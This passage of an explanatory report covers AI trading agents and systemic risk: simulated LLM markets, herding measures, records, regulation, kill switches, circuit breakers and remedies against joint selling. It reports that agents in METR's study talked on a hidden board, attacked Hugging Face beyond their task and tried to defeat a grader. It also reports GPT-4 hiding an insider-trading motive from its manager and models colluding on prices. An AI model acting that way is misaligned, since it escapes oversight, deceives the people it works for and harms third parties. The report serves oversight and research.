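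This is consistent with a loop between posts and prices, but it doesn't measure how much the posts contributed. The rumor test changed only the news, so agents might have sold just as much after reading the false stories without the forum. Yang and colleagues also report that agents split into like-minded groups, but this is partly due to the forum's design, which shows agents the posts of similar traders.

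TwinMarket is best known for simulating 1,000 agents, but its results on beliefs and rumors come from runs with 100. Yang and colleagues found that the price index in the larger run moved similarly to the real one. This is weak evidence that the agents interacted as investors do, because they were reading real news from those months and GPT-4o may have been trained on data from part of the same period. The simulation also reproduced some statistical features of share prices, such as clusters of volatile days, but much simpler models with fixed trading rules can do that too.

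### Whether LLM traders behave as instructed

These simulations rely on prompts to create different kinds of investor. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), GPT-4o agents told to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers generally did so, even when it lost them money. Lopez-Lira warns that if many traders use similar models and prompts, this obedience could make them trade alike without coordinating. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't measure how closely the trades of agents with similar prompts matched.

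The same work shows how the choice of agents can shape a result. When the price started at half of fundamental value, it rose towards that value, but when it started at double, it stayed high for all 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the agents were better at correcting underpricing than overpricing. But two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and agents could not sell shares they did not own. Either the extra optimism or the lack of short selling would help to keep a price too high.

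Agents follow finer instructions less reliably. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested TwinMarket and another simulator, StockAgent, by giving agents the same information and making their descriptions more cautious in five steps. Orders should have shrunk or stayed the same at each step, but they grew at some point in five of six combinations of simulator and investor type. For instance, StockAgent's value investors increased their orders from 0.26% to 2.10% of their wealth when the description changed from the second most cautious to the most cautious. There were only ten decisions per description, so some of these increases could be due to chance.

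Cao and colleagues also reworded descriptions without changing their meaning. In 44% of comparisons, the rewording changed the agents' actions more than repeating the same prompt did. The researchers were promoting their own simulator, which uses explicit formulas to set order sizes, and they used a small model, Qwen3-8B. Larger models may follow such descriptions better. But if a paraphrase can change the trades, a simulation that uses one wording may be of little use for predicting the trades of customers who each use their own.

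Adding more agents did not always make the simulations more accurate. In a six-day comparison with real prices, StockAgent's error fell as the number of agents grew from 50 to 500, while TwinMarket's fell and then rose.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested behavior over a simulated year. Every ten trading days, 32 agents chose between trading on company accounts and trading on price patterns. Half had a prompt giving them a particular trait, and the researchers checked whether those agents switched styles as financial theory predicts:

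| Trait in the prompt | Predicted behavior | Models that showed it, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Sticking with a style after losses | 4 |
| Herding | Moving to the more popular style | 1 |
| Attention to others' gains | Moving to the more profitable style | 1 |
| Attention to mispricing | Moving to company accounts when prices stray from value | 0 |

The results for loss aversion are strong, but the two isolated successes are weak evidence. Each only just passed the usual test for significance. Li and colleagues ran 16 such tests, and about one in twenty will pass by luck. The missing response to mispricing matters most for stability, because that response would bring a wrong price back towards value.

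An agent's explanation may not reveal what the agent will do next either. In one bubble that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported, the price stopped rising when an agent lowered its forecast, even though the agent's written reasoning in that round was that the price would rise further.

### What simulations can establish

A simulation can prove that something is possible. Saxena and colleagues' mixed market shows that LLM traders can fail to steady prices even without an outside disturbance. A simulation can also isolate a cause, because researchers can change one setting and hold the rest fixed, which is almost never possible in a real market.

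Simulations can't yet provide the probability of a real crash. Bubbles formed in about half the runs, but that result applies to six particular models under one price formula, and nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for the stock market. Even if simulated learners behave as they would in a real market, as Goldstein argues, researchers would still have to simulate the right agents in the right market.

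The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building an artificial market for LLM portfolio managers with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare these managers with others that follow fixed rules, and examine how they interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. A poster for *Project Logos* adds that the researchers want to find out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify trouble under stress, and which interventions change their behavior. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. When BIS updated the project's page in June 2026, the work was still going on and the page gave no results.

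### The agents that found a message board

Tests of single agents would have missed a group outcome that emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

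Agents' posts changed what other agents did. On July 11, one agent found a way to attack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and another reproduced the method and posted it on the agents' message board. About 700 agents took part, and hundreds dropped other work to do so. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. Some agents recruited others and pressed them to run experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own exercises.

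The agents also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers to their exercises, but they assumed from a published paper that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Agents that arrived later could pick up the belief from the board. The group devoted much of its effort over the following days to defeating the nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

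The shared goal and the similar models probably account for part of this uniform behavior. But an agent had to learn of the posted method before it could use it, and the sudden change of direction on July 11 is hard to explain without the posts. METR's counts are estimates because it relied on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyze most of the records. OpenAI later said that agents had been using such message boards during training since May, so there were earlier signs, whether or not anyone noticed them.

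Unlike a market, the message board had no prices, and an agent that thought the others were wrong could not profit by betting against them, as a trader sometimes can. The share of agents that joined the attack therefore cannot be used to estimate how many trading agents would follow a post.

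## What can be monitored

METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because one company, OpenAI, held the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. In a financial market, many organizations each hold only part of the equivalent records.

### Who holds the records

An observer looking for a loop between agents, posts and prices would need five kinds of record:

| Record | What it could reveal | Who holds it | What is usually missing |
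|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades | Whether agents buy and sell together | Exchanges and brokers | Which orders came from AI agents |
| Positions and loans | How much agents might have to sell | Trading firms, brokers and lenders | Totals across firms |
| Posts and who read them | What influenced an agent, and whom it influenced | Social platforms, though anyone can read public posts | The link between a social media account and a trading account |
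| Models and versions | Whether agents are likely to share errors | The agent's owner, and the AI company if it hosts the model | A list of which traders use which model |
| Instructions and memory | What an agent is trying to do, and what it believes | The agent's owner, and partly the AI company | A way to compare them across owners |

An AI company that hosts a model receives the text that its customers' agents send, which usually includes the agents' instructions. It may not see whether an order went through, or be able to tell a live agent from one in a backtest. If an agent's owner runs an open model on their own computer, no AI company sees what the agent sends. The owner's records can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues point out that companies update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one that made a trade.

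A broker that supplies agents, as Robinhood does, can see more because it can connect each agent's model and instructions to its orders and positions. It can't see agents at other brokers, and it would have to search social media for anything its customers' agents post there.

Anyone can see trades and balances on a public blockchain. But a wallet address doesn't show who owns it or whether a program controls it, and one agent can use many wallets. Trading can also move off the blockchain. Most of the trading in GOAT eventually shifted to futures, and exchanges such as Binance match those orders in their own systems.

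### A measure of herding

Suppose an observer does know which traders are agents. The standard way to check whether a group trades on the same side is a measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992. For one share in one period, it is

H = |p − E(p)| − AF

Here p is the proportion of the group's active traders who bought more than they sold. E(p) is the expected proportion, usually the group's average across all shares in that period. AF is the average gap between p and E(p) that chance would produce if every trader decided independently.

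Suppose that 20 agents trade a share, 16 of them buy, and one would expect half to buy. The gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. But 20 coin tosses rarely give exactly ten heads, and the average distance from half is

AF = (1/20) × Σ |k − 10| × C(20, k)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.088

where k runs from 0 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of 20. H is therefore about 0.21. For comparison, Lakonishok and colleagues found an average of only 0.027 among American pension fund managers.

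The correction for chance matters most in small groups. If four out of five agents buy, the gap is still 0.30, but chance accounts for 0.19 of it and H is only 0.11. If 80 out of 100 buy, H is 0.26. A single high score is also weak evidence. Twenty independent traders would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 about 1.2% of the time, so an observer who checked 1,000 shares would find about 12 such splits by chance. Averaging H over many shares solves this, because H averages zero when traders act independently.

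Despite its name, the measure can't distinguish herding from a correct response to the same news. If a drug fails its trial and all 20 agents read the announcement and sell, H is 0.41, the highest possible score for 20 agents when half are expected to buy. H would also be 0.41 if one agent had panicked and the other 19 had copied it. Checking whether the price later recovers helps show whether the agents were right to sell, but not whether they copied one another.

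The measure can also miss market-wide selling. If 80% of agents sell every share they hold, the expected proportion of buyers, E(p), falls to 20% in that period, and no single share stands out. An observer monitoring systemic risk should therefore take E(p) from calmer periods. The measure counts traders and ignores the size of their trades, so an agent selling $100 of shares counts as much as one selling $100 million.

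### Positions and the timing of posts

Position data solve the problem of size. An observer can calculate how closely the daily changes in each pair of agents' positions match, and average the results to get a correlation, ρ. From the variance formula for shared errors, N agents are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 agents and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3.3. Unlike a count of buyers and sellers, positions can also give a warning before anyone trades, particularly if the observer knows how much the agents have borrowed and at what prices their lenders would force them to sell.

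A low correlation is only partly reassuring. Agents that buy for different reasons in calm markets may all sell when prices fall, and the data won't show this until it happens. A high correlation may be harmless if, for example, the agents all track the same index and their owners rarely withdraw money.

To find out whether an agent profits from its audience, an observer has to compare the times of its posts and trades. Suppose an agent praises a token in 50 posts in a month and buys it in the hour before 30 of them. If it buys the token in 10% of all hours, only about five of the posts would follow a purchase by chance. A rising price could have prompted both the purchases and the posts, so the observer should also look at how often the agent bought in hours when the price rose as much but it didn't post. Even then, an honest analyst may buy before publishing, so the observer should also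 check whether the agent sold to the followers who bought.

Such tests need precise timestamps. In April 2025, share prices began to rise three minutes before the best-known post of the false tariff headline, which daily data would not show. The tests also need the platform's own logs. Moltbook once had a flaw that let anyone edit existing posts, so a later copy of the site might not match what agents had read. Platform logs could also show when an agent retrieved a post. If the agent bought something two seconds after that, it would be better evidence that the post influenced the agent than a purchase two seconds after the post was published.

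### What trading systems record

In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues applied a simple test to research on trading agents: could a reviewer reconstruct a single decision from the records alone? That takes five things:

- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- a link between each order and the intention behind it
- the model's version and settings
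- any human approval or override

Each study recorded at most three of the five. Alpha Arena, one of those that recorded three, was a contest in which six LLMs traded crypto futures with real money. It kept the inputs, the reasoning and the justification for each order.

Agents' stated reasoning was among the most commonly recorded items, but it is poor evidence of why an agent acted. In one experiment in the survey, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. Reading an agent's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect collusion. In a pricing experiment, even the model with the most faithful reasoning kept prices above the competitive level.

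Studies rarely compared an agent's records with those of an exchange, a broker or a blockchain, although this check can catch simple errors. Lobstar Wilde's notes left out the 5% of the LOBSTAR supply that it held, and comparing them with its wallet before the purchase would have revealed the tokens.

Reviewers can also check a decision by running it again, but frontier models gave the same answer to identical inputs only 50–96% of the time. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20–42% accurate. If the answer changes, a reviewer needs to know the model's version and settings to rule out an update as the cause.

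Firms may want to use AI to read all these records. Ren and colleagues propose an AI auditor that works only from records it can't change and runs on a different family of models from the agent it checks, with a person signing off on its findings. One study they cover suggests this caution is sensible, because LLMs that monitored simulated traders relied partly on names that gave away each agent's role. Removing the names lowered a standard detection score by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler detector did better.

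Current rules leave much of this monitoring optional. American guidance on banks' models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. The EU's AI Act requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, but doesn't list algorithmic trading as high-risk. American brokers must keep electronic records in a form that reveals tampering, but the rule doesn't specify whether an agent's prompts and memory count as records.

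The most important gap for systemic risk is at the market level. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied the herding measure or the correlation of positions to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. They call their classification of what each study recorded provisional because one person did it, often from summaries. Trading firms and regulators may also run such tests privately.

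Ren and colleagues suggest starting with public contests like Alpha Arena, where researchers can check the trades on a blockchain. But a contest with six agents would need many rounds, because at least five out of six independent traders end up on the same side by chance about 22% of the time.

### What regulators asked for in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed AI agents on November 19 and judged that use of them in systemically important functions was still limited (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). In March it had found little evidence that the financial system was using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

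The committee discussed faster movements of deposits and investments, destabilizing interactions between agents at different firms, and loops in which agents reinforce one another's behavior. It also called for traceability, which it described as identifying "which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions". It said authorities might struggle to identify and contain failures without traceability.

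The committee concluded that firms' own controls would have to evolve and that someone would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate. The record includes no method for the Bank to measure herding among agents and no threshold above which adoption would stop counting as limited. The Bank's new reporting requirements cover firms' suppliers but not their agents' trades.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has focused on individual firms. In June, FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), they cover governance, the management of AI systems from selection to human oversight, and cyber risks. Good records within each firm would make monitoring across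 firms easier, but wouldn't replace it.

The practices are also voluntary. GFMA (2026), an industry group, asked that neither the practices nor the case studies published with them become prescriptive. Firms can adapt the practices, but a regulator can compare agents across firms only if the firms keep similar records.

The final report kept the number of practices at 12, according to the FSB's *Financial Innovation* page. The page also summarizes a warning from the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk. At a meeting in November, the board made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). The board also raised concerns there about the debt that funds AI investment, so its work on AI may not focus on trading agents.

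### Identifying agents and their models

An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's orders and accounts. A register would connect the code to the agent's owner and permissions. The Financial Policy Committee's call for traceability suggests a system like this, though the Committee didn't specify a design. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) had proposed identifiers and activity logs for AI agents in general. EU rules already require trading firms to label orders that an algorithm generates and to identify the algorithm.

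If agents' trades carried identifiers, regulators could calculate the herding measure for agents alone. If social media accounts carried the same identifiers, regulators could also match posts with trades. But they would miss agents that trade through their owner's ordinary login, and anyone trying to manipulate a market would have good reason to avoid using an identifier.

A permanent public code would also let anyone link all of an agent's trades and posts, and perhaps work out its owner's finances or trade against its strategy. Exchanges could limit this by keeping the codes private and letting only regulators see who owns each agent. Privacy would be harder to protect on a public blockchain, where anyone can see the trades.

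Regulators could also ask firms which models they use. British authorities will start getting part of this information on March 18, 2027, when new rules will require firms to report the outside suppliers they depend on. *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, recommends that financial institutions keep a central inventory of their AI. Such an inventory would make more detailed reports easier to produce.

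Such reports could show that many firms depend on one AI company. They would be less useful for predicting whether the firms' agents will act alike. Models from different companies can make similar mistakes, and a list of suppliers would not include settings such as the step-by-step reasoning that led Qwen3-14B to form bubbles. More detailed reports would help, but they would also contain more trade secrets, and a leak could help competitors copy a firm's strategy.

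### Disclosure by AI companies

AI companies could report how much their customers use their models for trading. The reports would cover hobbyists and small crypto traders, who don't file reports as banks do. They could also reveal sudden changes, such as a hundredfold increase in requests to sell one company's shares. In November, the Financial Policy Committee said that Britain's regime for critical suppliers would only partly address the risks from frontier AI and that the authorities would keep assessing the systemic risks posed by AI providers, but it didn't propose usage reports of this kind.

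The figures would miss open models that people run themselves, which the committee said were becoming more capable. They might also count backtests as live trading, and an AI company can't always tell what another firm's software does with its model's answers.

Disclosure would also require AI companies to analyze text that customers may consider private. Reporting only totals would reduce the intrusion, and Anthropic already publishes aggregate statistics on how people use its models. But even totals could be worth trading on if they showed that thousands of agents were about to sell the same stock, so companies would need to strictly limit which employees could see them and might have to delay publishing them.

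### Test scenarios and simulated markets

A regulator could give many agents the same invented situations and compare their answers, without waiting for them to trade. The Financial Policy Committee endorsed rigorous testing of AI models by specialists such as Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't propose a common set of trading scenarios. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that financial authorities should have AI systems that can communicate directly with those of private firms. Such a link would let an authority present the same hypothetical shock to many firms at once.

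In Wang and Saxena's tests with false headlines, two models always sold on an unsourced report. A regulator that found the same weakness in agents managing billions of dollars could warn their owners before a real hoax appeared.

Testers would have to use each agent's actual instructions and settings, and repeat each scenario several times, because the answers vary. They would also need to keep the scenarios secret and replace them often. Otherwise developers could train models to pass, or a model might recognize a scenario, as Gemini seems to have recognized the 2013 hoax. The tests need no customer data, but firms might object that outsiders could work out an agent's strategy by questioning it thoroughly.

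Supervisors are turning to simulations to see how agents behave together. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was working with international counterparts to understand how agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. Project Logos has a similar purpose.

A simulated copy of the actual financial system would need much more data than an artificial market, including data on real positions, loans and agents. It could show, for example, whether sales by one group of agents would force another group to sell. It would miss agents that nobody had reported, and it would go out of date whenever an owner changed a prompt or a company updated a model.

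It would also pose the greatest risk to confidentiality. Anyone who stole the data could see which borrowers would have to sell if prices fell, and could try to push prices low enough to force those sales. Supervisors could reduce this risk by using invented borrowers whose combined totals match those of the real ones, but the simulation might then miss the one large borrower whose forced sales would matter most.

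## Limits, halts and liability

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it reveals. The available controls apply to a single agent, the firm that runs it, or the whole market.

### Limits on a single agent

The simplest control is a spending cap, which Robinhood's customers can already set. A cap protects an agent's owner from ruin, but it only loosely limits what many agents do together. Robinhood's customers had opened 150,000 accounts for agents by September. If each account had a cap of $1,000 a day, the agents could still buy $150 million of one company's shares in a day.

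The software that enforces a cap has to run outside the language model and calculate the value of each transaction itself. Lobstar Wilde gave away a large sum because it had the wrong figure for its holdings, so a cap based on the agent's own estimate would have let the transfer through. A rule that a person must approve large transactions needs the same independent calculation, and it should also count the day's total, because an agent can split a $50,000 order into fifty smaller ones. Approval works best when requests are rare, since a person who sees hundreds of them will soon stop reading them. Breeden said in June that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

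A delay between reading a post and trading on it gives people time to correct a false report. The rally on the false tariff headline of April 2025 peaked seven minutes after the best-known post, so a 15-minute delay would have kept agents from buying into it. But if no correction arrives during the wait, the delay only slows the feedback loop and leaves its gain unchanged. If all agents wait exactly 15 minutes, their orders also arrive together, so random delays would be better.

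A broker or regulator could also forbid trading agents from posting, so that training on trading profits could not influence what they post. But an owner could run one agent to trade and another to post, and reward both from the same profits, so the rule would have to cover owners as well. The rule would also stop honest agents that disclose their holdings from posting. A milder rule would let an agent trade and post, but bar it from selling an asset for a few days after recommending it.

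Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy goals in agents' objectives. An earlier example shows why this is difficult. A manipulator who moved a share's price by $1 made $3,000 from traders who follow prices. If the developer subtracts $3,000 from the agent's reward for a $1 move, the scheme no longer pays. But two manipulators who buy together make $6,000 each, so a penalty that counts only an agent's own price impact leaves each of them with $3,000. The right penalty therefore depends on other agents' actions, which the developer can't see. A penalty for moving prices also discourages an agent from buying underpriced shares, even though doing so would help the market. If only one firm adopted such an objective, it would probably earn less than its rivals.

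### Knight Capital and the firm's controls

Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Its trading software followed fixed rules rather than using AI. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, and the eighth server still had the Power Peg code. Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order. But years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares, so the function kept sending orders.

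The server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in some of those stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. A switch that cut all the servers off from the market would have worked even though nobody yet understood the fault. The case for halting trading before investigating is even stronger with an AI agent, because its reasons for trading may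 be much harder to find.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed similar controls for AI in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). The trade publication Global Trading, in an article of the same title, reported his warning that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

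A kill switch leaves the firm holding whatever the agent had bought. If the agent was partway through a trade that would have offset a risk, stopping it can increase the firm's exposure. If many firms stop trading at once, as they did in the flash crash of May 2010, there are fewer buy orders in the order book, and the remaining sales move the price further.

The switch also has to work without the agent's cooperation. A firm can have its broker block the account, so that orders fail whatever the agent tries. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

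### Circuit breakers and their record

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when a price moves too far too fast. The best example of one working is the five-second pause that ended the fall in futures in 2010. After that crash, American exchanges introduced pauses for single shares, and in 2013 they began to replace these with price bands. For large companies, the bands normally lie 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading is stuck at a band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes. Separate breakers halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close, and end trading for the day at 20%.

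The bands were tested hardest on August 24, 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. An SEC research note counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, mostly in the funds. Market makers price such a fund from the shares it holds and limit their risk by trading those shares. With many of the shares halted or not yet open, they could do neither with confidence, so they offered much lower prices or withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter while the index was down about 5%. Each halt made sense for the share or fund concerned, but together the halts removed information that traders needed to price other securities.

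China's circuit breaker of January 2016 is the best-known evidence that a halt can speed up selling. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if the index fell 7%. On January 4, the breaker's first day in force, the index hit the first limit and then reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, it hit the first limit less than 15 minutes after the market opened, and the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

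Economists call this the magnet effect. A trader who needs to sell today and expects trading to halt when the market is down 7% has a strong reason to sell when it is down 5.5%, and each such sale brings the halt closer. As in a run on a fund, the first to leave get out and the rest are stuck. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, derives the effect in a theoretical model in which traders reduce their positions before a halt because they won't be able to adjust them during it.

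The Chinese case doesn't show how much of the fall the breaker caused, because investors were also worried about the currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The American market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, and the market didn't reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. The wider gap between the American thresholds may have helped, though the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily that month.

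AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. An LLM agent can read the exchange's rules and work out how close a halt is, and a reinforcement learner can learn that selling before a halt is profitable. A halt would also give agents time to read a denial of a false report, so its value depends on whether they use that time to check the report or just to queue more sales.

Breeden said that the Bank's work with the BIS and the Bundesbank could also examine whether markets need a market-wide kill switch to restrict or halt all trading if malfunctioning AI set off a crash. To stop only the agents, exchanges would first have to know which orders came from them. Stopping the agents might also remove the traders who were correcting the price. In Ross and colleagues' market with ordinary commentary, for example, it would have left only noise traders.

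In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers, the economist Markus Brunnermeier argues for segmented markets, with a separate market for people as a fallback. He worries that agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. The human market would keep working if the agents' market failed. But it would need enough traders in normal times to have useful prices, and agents would have a reason to trade there through human accounts.

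### A model of automated wealth management

Circuit breakers act after a fall has begun. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates ways to make agents less likely to sell together in the first place. Each simulated investor has an agent that gives advice, checks risk and trades, and the agents share a handful of AI models.

Every day, the agents form views on 20 shares. Each view has a part common to all models, a part specific to the agent's model and a part specific to its client. Views are more favourable for shares that have recently risen. An agent acts on a new view only when its client starts a conversation. The chance that a client does so is 10% after a day with no market movement, 25% after a typical move and 55% after a move three times as large.

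The risk check runs daily without a conversation. Half the agents follow a volatility target. An agent with a 12% target keeps three quarters of its normal shareholding when recent volatility is 16%. Three in ten agents halve their shareholding once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. These sales lower prices and raise volatility, which can trigger more sales. Price impact grows with the square root of unabsorbed selling, so four times as much selling moves the price twice as far.

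Kohli used stock returns from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022. Kohli based the assumed market shares of AI providers on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%, and used Ross and colleagues' estimates of how similar the models' views are. Nobody has measured how much of the stock market AI agents manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%, with 5% as the baseline.

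The agents' views are worth the following number of independent ones, however many clients there are:

1/[(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of a view's variance that is specific to the client (0.4), ρ is the share of the remaining variance that is common to all models (0.48), and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares (0.66). The result is 2.0. With a very large number of equally popular providers, H would be close to zero, but the result would rise only to 3.5.

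Kohli measured joint selling by the five-day price fall that the agents themselves cause, using the size of fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. Annual volatility rose only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator watching only volatility would have missed the problem.

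Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the low point of 2008 slightly shallower, because they had sold early and were already buying back. In this model, the agents are more dangerous in fast crashes than in long declines.

### Which remedies reduced joint selling

Kohli then compared each remedy with the baseline, using the same clients, views and share returns:

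| Remedy | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Spreading trades over ten days | −36% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| Capping agents' joint trading after heavy flows | −27% to −59% |
| Five-day trades, varied settings and a cap | −63% |
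| The same, plus ten providers and more personal advice | −62% |

The noise also made agents trade about eleven times as much and cost clients the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year. The tightest cap was in force on 54% of days, which makes it more of a permanent limit than an emergency measure. In the three-part combination, a looser cap was needed on only 0.7% of days, because the other two measures had already spread out most of the selling. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from the combination, which cut joint selling by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

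The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. Varying the settings worked best when all the agents used volatility targets, because they then responded differently to the same rise in volatility. Slower trading worked best when all the agents used the 15% loss rule, because each large sale did less damage and so triggered fewer others.

Using more AI providers didn't help because the agents mostly acted on their views by selling some companies' shares to buy others, which had little effect on the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, made agents sell everything at once.

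This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk rules are ordinary formulas that stay the same whichever AI model an agent uses, so changing the model can't directly change when the agent cuts risk. If the language model itself decided when to sell, as it did in Wang and Saxena's tests with fake headlines, a mixture of models might well reduce joint selling.

Model diversity protects against a fault in one model, but not against false information that misleads all of them. Kohli's own test with false information supports this. When a false pessimistic signal reached agents on every model, prices fell by about 1.2%, whether or not one provider dominated. When it reached only the dominant provider's agents, prices fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

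Kohli also recommends diversity as a remedy for crowding into single shares, but the evidence is thin. Making advice more personal reduced this crowding, while the effect of adding providers was too small to distinguish from chance. In other settings, diversity weakened collusion in most of Keppo and colleagues' markets, but a mixture of six models formed bubbles in about half of Saxena and colleagues' runs.

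Kohli's model is useful for comparing remedies for automatic risk rules, but a loop driven by posts could respond differently to those remedies. The agents in the model are not language models, and they don't read or write posts. The model also omits traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them.

### Measuring the danger without collecting clients' trades

Kohli also proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate from total flows and public prices:

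10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

Y is a constant for price impact, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading as a share of market volume. The last term, κ, is a feedback gain, which a regulator would estimate by multiplying how strongly the agents' trades move prices by how strongly the agents react to the previous day's price move. In an invented example with Y at 1, σ at 1%, s at 4% and κ at 0.2, the index is 25. If κ rises to 0.6, the index doubles to 50.

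To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 markets with random settings and used the first half of each to forecast joint selling in the second. In the 80 markets held back, the index explained 56% of the variation in joint selling. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the similarity of their views 12% and the concentration of AI providers none.

But the index did just as well without κ, because the square-root price impact kept the gain low in these markets. The test therefore shows little about whether the index would warn of a loop that was close to running away. The index and the simulated markets also use the same formula for price impact, which gives the index an advantage it might not have in a real market.

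A regulator would need totals from every platform, and platforms can't simply hand over their clients' trades. Kohli's solution uses the fact that a sum is enough to reveal correlation. Each platform scales its clients' net trades so that each client's have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and adds them up. If S is the total for N clients, then

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

where ρ is the average correlation between clients. For 1,000 independent clients, the average of S² is 1,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 301,000, and dividing N² by this gives 3.3 independent decision-makers.

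The platforms would use a cryptographic method to combine their sums and reveal only the grand total. They would also add random noise, so the published total hardly depends on any one client. The noise barely affects the estimate, because the signal from correlated trading grows with the square of the number of clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the typical error was 0.2%.

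The same totals could trigger the cap on agents' joint trading. With 10 million clients, the cap worked as well as it did with exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy, the noise triggered it on an additional 23% of days. The method assumes that platforms report honestly, and it leaves out agents that trade outside those platforms.

### Why crypto has no common brake

Crypto has no equivalent of the American market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading on every US stock exchange when it trips. A token can trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries and in automated pools on a blockchain, and no authority can halt them all. If one exchange stopped trading, selling could move to the others, and customers of the halted exchange might be unable to add collateral or close positions in time to avoid a forced liquidation elsewhere.

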